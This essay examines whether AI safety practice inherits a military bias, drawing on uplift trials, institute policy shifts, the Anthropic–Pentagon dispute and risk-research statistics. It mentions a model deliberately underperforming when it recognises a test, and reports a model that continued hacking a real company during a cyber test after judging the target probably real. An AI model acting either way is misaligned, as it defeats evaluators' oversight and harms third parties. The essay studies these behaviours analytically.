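RAND, which ran Cold War simulations with red and blue sides, also published one of the first trials of AI's biological-weapons risk, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The paper cites Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known nuclear strategist, on the importance of studying nuclear war. This citation documents an intellectual lineage that the shared term "red team" could not establish by itself.

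The main experiment used 12 teams of three people, who played malicious groups in four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9.

RAND combined the biological score and the operational score by multiplying them and taking the square root, so that strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave

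√(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37

No plan was good enough to carry out. An ordinary average would have been 2.88. Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have appeared by chance about 64 percent of the time.

The result applies only to models from the summer of 2023, and it was weak evidence even about them. Because there were so few teams, differences in skill mattered more than access to a model. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so the experiment partly tested its safeguards. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither this study nor another early experiment should be considered conclusive.

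Two larger studies from February 2026 had different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did even better, which suggests the novices did not know how to use them most effectively.

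Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how language models affect novices' performance in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to learn procedures that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use a language model. Half could use the leading models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and the other half could not.

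| Trial | What it measured | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Average score of written plans, from 1 to 9 | 3.52 | 3.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based problems, relative to the internet group | 1 | 4.16 |
| Hong and colleagues | Participants who completed the core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the laboratory trial, five people without AI and four with it finished the core sequence, too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through most of the steps. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand movements that are hard to describe.

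These trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not establish an upper limit on how much newer models can help. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the documentation for Anthropic's later Mythos Preview model, reports that average scores in a written virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for people using that model as an agent. The trials also studied novices, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university biology could benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model able to recognize a trial might underperform in it.

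### The comparison group

A developer can make uplift look smaller by giving the comparison group more help. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the comparison was with a rival model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet. Reflection wanted to know how much danger its release would add, a reasonable question if would-be attackers can already use Kimi K3.

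But if every company does this, small increases can add up. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10 percent more likely to succeed than the model before it. After ten releases, the attacker is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely to succeed, although each comparison showed only a 10 percent increase. A small trial would probably miss a 10 percent increase. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons avoids this problem by comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

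### From safety institutes to security

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its first program covered dual-use abilities, loss of control over AI, and effects on society, including privacy, biased answers and trust in institutions. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, emphasized chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and added a team on criminal misuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

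This is an unusually clear case of an official document setting a failure aside during a turn toward security. The government said it wanted to concentrate on the most serious risks, and it did not present this as a lesson from defense work. The institute also kept some work outside security. Its May 2025 research agenda still included AI's influence on people, and its researchers continued to study political persuasion, a danger much like that of slanted news summaries.

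The founding announcement of the American institute, part of NIST, promised standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content. In March 2025 NIST sent its partner researchers a revised agreement that omitted the authentication work and earlier references to AI safety and fairness, and it asked them to help reduce "ideological bias." In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new role was to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American AI with foreign systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation.

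CAISI has nevertheless measured one diffuse harm. In September 2025, it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese government about four times as often as American models did. A slight political slant is hard to measure in any model, so difficulty alone does not explain which slants the center looked for. This one was a national-security matter because it involved a foreign rival.

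### Nuclear secrets and a narrower policy

A company can hire biologists to judge a model's answers about biology, but much of what testers would need to know about nuclear weapons is classified. So in April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The agency's experts tested Claude models and supplied indicators of worrying conversations, which the two organizations used to develop a filter that separates such conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

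Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests on invented conversations. In real use, students and engineers vastly outnumber people planning a weapon, so even a low error rate could make many of the alarms false, as with Patriot and friendly aircraft.

Six months later, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. The new policy did not explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The policy kept chemical and biological weapons, and it describes the most dangerous new ones as those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Because the company separated these weapons from nuclear and radiological ones, with which they had been grouped since 1948, and used a pandemic as its measure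 of harm, military habit is less likely to be the only reason biology is still on the list.

### Claude and the Pentagon

Civilian models have moved into military use. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

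The dispute over these two limits escalated quickly in 2026:

- **January.** Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" language in AI contracts.
- **February 24.** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.
- **March 3.** Hegseth formally declared that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
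- **March 6.** The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Courts have disagreed about whether these measures are legal. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling still let the Pentagon choose another supplier. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law.

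On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

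Uplift trials would not have raised either of the disputed issues, because they test what a terrorist or criminal could do with a model, while the disputed limits concern what an authorized government customer may do with it. Mass surveillance could also do diffuse harm. Anthropic dealt with these dangers through its contracts. It could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it had other customers, an advantage few AI laboratories had when ARPA funded them.

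### The charge of safety revisionism

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West think AI companies have taken too little from older military and nuclear safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse the industry of "safety revisionism," by which they mean using established safety terms for weaker practices.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, later helped found formal risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate a technology's dangers and society should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI has no such agreed limit, so companies in effect set their own.

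Khlaaf and West compare the older meanings of three terms with the way AI companies use them. Safety used to mean preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings in a particular use, but companies often use it for a model's general abilities or its agreement with human aims. A safety case should show that a system meets a limit somebody has already set, but Google DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the limit. Red teaming a chatbot for bad answers does not establish that it is reliable enough for a given military task. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general.

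Khlaaf and West apply this criticism to Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defense. The task force tested general capabilities instead of starting from military safety standards. The Pentagon followed it with a unit for rapid experiments. Khlaaf and West fear that officials will see familiar safety terms and approve systems that would fail the older tests.

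Industrial standards commonly use four levels of reliability for safety functions. A function at the lowest level may fail in 1 to 10 percent of the cases in which it is needed, and one at the highest level in no more than 0.01 percent. In the 2025 competition to attack AI agents, about 3 percent of attempts succeeded, which would meet only the lowest level. The comparison is rough because attackers choose their attempts, while engineers usually calculate for random faults.

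The paper makes a good case that the words have changed meaning, but it does not identify a military system that won approval because of the change. Older standards did not guarantee safety either, as the Patriot shootings show. Those standards also do not necessarily give more weight to diffuse harms. On one of the two scales Starr described, disabling one person for a year counts as worse than disabling 365 people for a day each.

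### Rare attacks with many victims

Anthropic acknowledges that an AI-assisted biological attack is unlikely, and argues that the possible consequences justify the attention. Suppose AI adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that would kill a million people. The expected toll is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 deaths a year

That would outweigh a common fault that kills 30 people a year. But if the added chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 10 deaths and the common fault is worse. Nobody can measure such probabilities well enough to be sure which figure is closer.

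Mouton and colleagues count 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about fifty years, with an average of 0.25 deaths per biological attack. This is good evidence that such attacks have been difficult, but it is weak evidence about the chance of an enormous one, especially if AI removes some of the difficulty. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, so developers cannot wait for the first complaints before acting, as they can with common faults.

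These are strong reasons to test for weapons risks before releasing a model, even when the tests are imperfect. They do not address Khlaaf and West's main concern, which is how well a model works when the armed forces use it. A model could refuse every question about biological weapons and still mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

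## Does the inheritance bias which failures get attention?

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teaming's military past led to the view that hostile actors cause harm, and that this view obscures the everyday problems of ordinary users. Critics could make the same charge against the other inherited methods. A testable version of the claim is that practices with military roots lead the field to favor deliberate attacks and sudden disasters over everyday malfunctions and diffuse harm, and that the field would not do so without those roots.

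The claim that the military inheritance biases attention fails if attacks and disasters do not get more than their share of it, or if people who never used a military method neglect the same harms. The historical cases cannot settle either point, because a history of red teaming will naturally focus on attackers.

### What researchers study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers by the risks they address. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main conferences on AI ethics. The other 1,780 were about AI safety. Because that field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, the researchers extended an earlier collection with work from laboratories and individual authors up to July 2025. One of the two researchers read each title and abstract and gave the paper up to three labels.

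| Risk | Field's list | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | Ethics | 843 |
| Poor modeling choices | Safety | 282 |
| Wrongly specified goals and rewards | Safety | 145 |
| Small input changes designed to fool a model | Safety | 130 |
| Reward hacking | Safety | 97 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules) | Safety | 82 |
| New or more effective cyberattacks | Safety | 40 |
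| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Safety | 21 |
| Emotional dependence on AI | Ethics | 17 |
| Fake identities and impersonation | Ethics | 12 |
| Malicious deepfakes | Safety | 6 |
| Sycophancy | Safety | 5 |

The categories on the safety list received about 3,500 labels. Roughly 12 percent of these concern hostile people, counting every kind of attack on a model as well as weapons, cyberattacks and coups. Another 46 percent concern noisy data, changing conditions and faulty design. Judging by these labels, safety researchers spend far more effort on malfunctions than on hostile people.

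In this count, a paper that mentions attackers only in its later pages would not get the label, and many of the papers on faulty design are ordinary technical work that some readers would not call safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) had earlier reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, and noise and outliers were the largest group there too. But one of its three main search terms was "robust," which would bring in many papers about noise. Its search also ended in November 2023 and missed much of what companies publish. The newer collection includes papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and still contains more work on malfunctions than on attacks.

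Diffuse harm also gets attention, but mostly from a different group of researchers. Discrimination is the most common subject in the collection, yet none of the 56 categories on the safety list is about it. About 95 percent of the papers hardly engage with the other field's concerns. A critic who reads only safety papers could reasonably conclude that nobody studies unfair decisions, even though hundreds of researchers work on little else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers both kinds of concern, with separate categories for misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks" such as effects on jobs.

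The tests that developers run on language models fit the claim better. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare how four widely used collections of test prompts define harm. AdvBench treats harm as a violation of the model's safety constraints, and BeaverTails defines it partly by whether a jailbreak succeeds. Bad advice given to a lonely user who hadn't tried to jailbreak the model might not count as a failure under either definition. In the safety papers, benchmarks and test environments also appear as a remedy 177 times and monitoring after release only 50 times, although many slow harms become visible only after release.

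Any bias seems to lie more in the tests than in the research. Four collections are too few to establish this, and collections for red teaming naturally emphasize attacks. To judge, an outsider would need to know whether developers test ordinary use as thoroughly as they test attacks, and developers publish too little to show this.

### What people report

Comparing research with events requires a common set of categories, which the MIT AI Risk Repository provides. Its 2026 edition collects 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). The frameworks present 35 percent of the risks as intentional and 35 percent as unintentional, and leave the intent unclear for the rest. People who thought mainly about enemies would presumably have produced a less even split.

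*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the repository with two other sources. The first is the risk sections of model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models on the website Hugging Face. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the 64,116 cards that had such sections. The second is the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm and had 869 incidents in January 2025. The middle column below uses the more detailed figures for 1,612 risks in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024).

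| Kind of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 15% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 26% | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 16% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 4% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 19% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

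Malicious use makes up a larger share of incidents than of either group's concerns. If the military inheritance biased attention toward malicious use, we would expect the opposite. Researchers also list social, economic and environmental harm, much of it diffuse, nearly five times as often as it appears in the incident record.

The difference has grown since then. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35 percent of all reported incidents, and 57 percent of those from 2025, to malicious actors. But 329 of the 426 malicious incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, which look nothing like the attacks a defense agency would plan for. For example, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

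More of the frameworks mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (57 percent) than fraud (40 percent), although each category makes up 5 percent of the listed risks. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that few recent malicious incidents were cyberattacks. The safety papers also give more attention to large-scale attacks, with 61 labels for weapons and cyberattacks and 6 for malicious deepfakes.

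The original claim therefore needs correcting. Researchers pay more attention to catastrophic attacks than to petty ones, but they do not especially favor attacks over accidents. A military inheritance could explain the focus on catastrophic attacks, since armies plan for states and terrorists rather than swindlers. Researchers may also judge that an attack with a million victims matters more than an attack with one.

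### What incident records leave out

The database counts each incident once, whatever its severity. A warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers counts the same as an image search that returned a Barbie doll as the first female "CEO", and an engineered pandemic would also count as one incident. The table therefore doesn't imply that researchers should spend 22 percent of their time on malicious use.

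Weighting the incidents by severity would help only if people agreed on how severe they were. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents give only a rough estimate, but agreement this low gives little reason to trust a severity ranking of the whole database.

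For the rarest disasters there may be nothing to weigh. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 2 percent a year. The chance that ten years pass without one is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

A clean record would then be the most likely result, even though the danger was serious. Conversely, ten years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual chance above about 26 percent, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. This assumes a constant annual chance, which is doubtful for a technology that changes so fast. Successful prevention would also produce a clean record.

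A rare type of failure can become more common. Rao and colleagues found that AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1 percent of incidents up to January 2025. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database recorded that, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 had broken into the systems of a real company whose domain name matched that of a fictional target. The model reportedly continued the attack after identifying the target as probably real. The test was a kind of red teaming, so a practice with military roots helped cause this accident.

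Slow harms are missing from the database for a different reason: it depends on news reports, and newspapers usually need an event to report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found no more than three social, economic or environmental incidents in any year, but AI may have done more damage of that kind than this count suggests. If a chatbot made a million people slightly more isolated, a reporter would have no date, place or victim to write about. NIST warns in a set of slides that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

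Incident counts are therefore least reliable for the two kinds of harm that the claim compares, sudden disasters and diffuse harm. They are more useful for common, visible failures with an identifiable victim, such as fraud. For fraud, the gap between what researchers study and what happens is hard to dismiss.

### Rival explanations

Several other causes could produce a preference for attacks and disasters. Each makes at least one prediction that a military inheritance does not.

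| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | Researchers study whatever they can score cheaply, whether or not it involves an attacker |
| Company liability | Developers warn about failures that others could blame on them, and less about crimes by strangers |
| Legal duties | Attention differs between countries and changes when a law takes effect |
| Press attention | Attention rises after a scandal, including one with no attacker |
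| Philosophical concern about extinction | Researchers study dangers that have never occurred and involve no human enemy |

Rao and colleagues suspect that experts overlook fraud and misinformation because these depend on unpredictable human behavior. Unlike the military explanation, this measurement problem explains why researchers neglect one kind of attack. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 and concludes that testers rely too much on text models and one-time tests, and so miss how systems interact with people. Testers with no military background would have the same reasons to prefer quick tests.

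Ease of measurement also helps explain why discrimination gets so much attention even though it can be diffuse. If a dataset records each applicant's sex, a researcher can calculate the difference in approval rates in an afternoon. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 370 papers on measures of fairness. But being easy to measure isn't enough to attract attention. They found only five papers on flattery, which a researcher can test for by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion.

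Fear of liability may explain some of the warnings on model cards. Developers write, for example, that a model is no substitute for professional legal advice. They seldom mention malicious use, perhaps because the victim of a deepfake scam will blame the scammer and may never learn which model made the video. The evidence for this explanation is weak, however, because many people who post models on Hugging Face are individuals with little fear of a lawsuit. About 83 percent of the cards with a risk section still contained the website's unfilled template, which suggests that many developers gave the risks no thought.

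The law can require tests that nobody would otherwise run. Eriksson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to check the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. European and British laws on online platforms also require audits for safety and fairness. If these laws influence which failures get attention, we would expect companies to test more for unfairness where the laws apply than elsewhere.

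Laws can carry military categories into civilian practice, so a legal explanation does not always exclude a military one. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, singled out the CBRN dangers that military planners group together. A company that tested for these dangers to comply with the order was both meeting a legal duty and using a military category.

The incident database is the best available comparison because it grew out of news reports rather than defense research. It still misses most diffuse harm, since newspapers have long been more likely to report a crash than a trend. This is strong evidence against the second half of the claim, that the neglect would not occur without military roots.

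The press can also draw attention to harms with no attacker. TIME reported that incidents involving human interaction with computers, including "ChatGPT psychosis," rose in 2025, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell. Psychosis can develop slowly over many conversations, but reporters could cover it once there were individual cases and a memorable name. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from more cases and how much from more coverage.

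Concern about extinction has its own philosophical literature. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh connect it with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and with longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations deserve great weight. They cite, among other works, a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how humanity might die out. On the longtermist view, a small chance of extinction can matter more than many ordinary accidents, because extinction would also prevent all later lives.

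The philosophical explanation accounts for some subjects that a military history does not. The safety papers received 120 labels for risks from instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, which would help an AI system achieve almost any other goal. Another 37 labels concern systems that improve themselves, and 34 concern systems that resist shutdown. Together these outnumber the labels for weapons and cyberattacks by three to one. The philosophical explanation also fits Anthropic's decision to keep biological weapons in its main safety policy and drop nuclear ones, since someone worried about extinction might fear a virus more than a nuclear weapon.

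The machines in these papers become dangerous by pursuing a badly chosen goal and need not be hostile. This weakens one possible defense of the military explanation, that treating a machine as an opponent is itself a military habit. Extinction would still be sudden in many of the papers' scenarios, so the philosophical explanation predicts part of the same imbalance.

None of these explanations accounts for everything, and several may apply at once. A company might test its models for biological weapons risks because its founders worry about extinction, a government asks it to, and a news story about a failure would be ruinous. The company's employees may not know which reason came first, so asking them might not help.

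A better test could compare papers by researchers with and without defense grants, matched by year and technique. This is possible because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published their labeled collection and many papers name their funders. If the military explanation is right, researchers with defense grants should study attacks and disasters more often, and the difference should shrink when they lose that funding. If both groups study these topics equally often, either the influence is weak or it has already spread to everyone. Distinguishing between those two possibilities would require studying a country or period that the military practices had not yet reached.

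### Engineering and slow harm

Safety engineering, which has partly military roots, is another possible source of bias. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) explains that traditional safety engineers tried to prevent catastrophic physical and environmental losses. For its own study, the paper defines an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behavior that causes "immediate technical harms." A user's growing isolation would not count, because it is neither immediate nor technical.

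The paper is close to the kind of evidence that would support the claim of an inherited bias, since its written definition of failure excludes slow harm. But it bases that definition on the AI Incident Database, not on a military standard. Researchers who study how software breaks also need some limit on what counts as a failure, whatever their field's history. The definition would be a problem mainly if developers used it to decide which harms deserved any attention.

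Khlaaf and West think AI companies have borrowed too little from older safety engineering. They would probably object more to the companies' loose standards than to a narrow definition of failure. But a company could have both faults, defining failure narrowly and setting no limit on how often it may happen.

### Failures that need no enemy

Some failures get much attention even though they involve no attacker and often no sudden disaster. The main example in safety research is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. The Air Force paid for some of the work that led to reinforcement learning, but that funding would not explain why researchers worry about a program that passes its tests by cheating. Developers have their own reason to worry, since a programming agent that cheats is a bad product. Reward hacking is also convenient to study because a researcher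 can inspect the program and see what it did.

Philosophers have another reason to care about reward hacking. A system that exploits a mistake in its reward today is a small, harmless version of one that might pursue a mistaken goal with much greater power. Reward hacking therefore interests both people who want a reliable product and people who fear extinction, whether or not they have a military background.

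Discrimination is a harder case for the claim because it can be the kind of everyday, diffuse harm that the field supposedly neglects, yet developers mention discrimination and toxic content more than any other kind of risk. American law has prohibited discrimination in lending since the 1970s, and civil rights law and campaigns gave researchers a vocabulary and a reason to compare outcomes between groups. Discrimination may get so much attention because people had already learned to look for it elsewhere.

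No comparable research tradition existed for flattery of users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model too flattering, and the episode was widely publicized. The collection that contains only five papers on sycophancy closed about ten weeks later, too soon to include most research that the episode might have prompted. A count of papers from 2026 would be a good test of how press attention affects research. A sharp rise would show that a scandal can draw researchers to a diffuse harm without any change in their methods or funding.

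These failures might have received even more attention without the military inheritance, and we can't rule that out by showing how much attention they did receive.

### Where the terms came from

If military thinking shaped the field mainly through its language, most safety terms should have military origins. The table gives an early documented use for each of thirteen terms. Earlier uses may exist, especially for common words.

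| Term | Early use | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A mark for measuring heights in land surveying | Civilian | Eriksson and colleagues |
| Failure mode | 1949 procedure for analyzing failures, on the standard account | Military | IEEE |
| Fault tree | About 1961, for the Minuteman missile | Military | Ericson |
| Red team | Cold War simulations, by the early 1960s | Military | Majumdar and colleagues |
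| Safety case | 1965, British nuclear power | Civilian | Feakins and colleagues |
| Threat model | 1967, as an idea about shared computers | Military and civilian | Ware |
| Explainable AI (XAI) | 2004, an Army training game | Military | van Lent and colleagues |
| Adversarial example | 2013, image recognition | Civilian | Szegedy and colleagues |
| Alignment | 2014, research on advanced AI | Civilian | Soares and Fallenstein |
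| Corrigibility | 2015, research on advanced AI | Civilian | Soares and colleagues |
| Reward hacking | 2016, machine learning | Civilian | Amodei and colleagues |
| Sycophancy | 2022, language models | Civilian | Perez and colleagues |
| Guardrails | 2023, software for controlling chatbots | Civilian | NVIDIA |

"Alignment" means agreement between an AI system's goals and those of people. Computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that researchers should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values." Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein used the word the same year in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit then working on the risks of superintelligent machines. In *Corrigibility* (2015), they and their colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" for a system's willingness to let people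 correct it or turn it off.

Alignment does have one documented link to wartime research. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016), an early technical paper on the problem, opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we should be sure the purpose put into a machine is the one we really want. The failure he described can happen without an enemy, so in this case an idea with military roots directed researchers toward a kind of malfunction.

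*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) popularized "reward hacking", using a cleaning robot as its main example. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022) applied "sycophancy", an old word for flattery, to language models. "Guardrails" had long been a metaphor for limits of many kinds when NVIDIA released the NeMo Guardrails software in April 2023. The metaphor does not imply an attacker, because a guardrail on a road protects careless drivers as well as reckless ones.

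The terms from defense work mostly describe ways to examine a system, while the newer civilian terms mostly describe things an AI system might do. These thirteen terms are not a representative sample, and a different selection could change this pattern. But it fits the evidence from the research papers and the test collections. AI safety researchers took several of their procedures from defense work and used them alongside other methods to study failures that they had named on their own.
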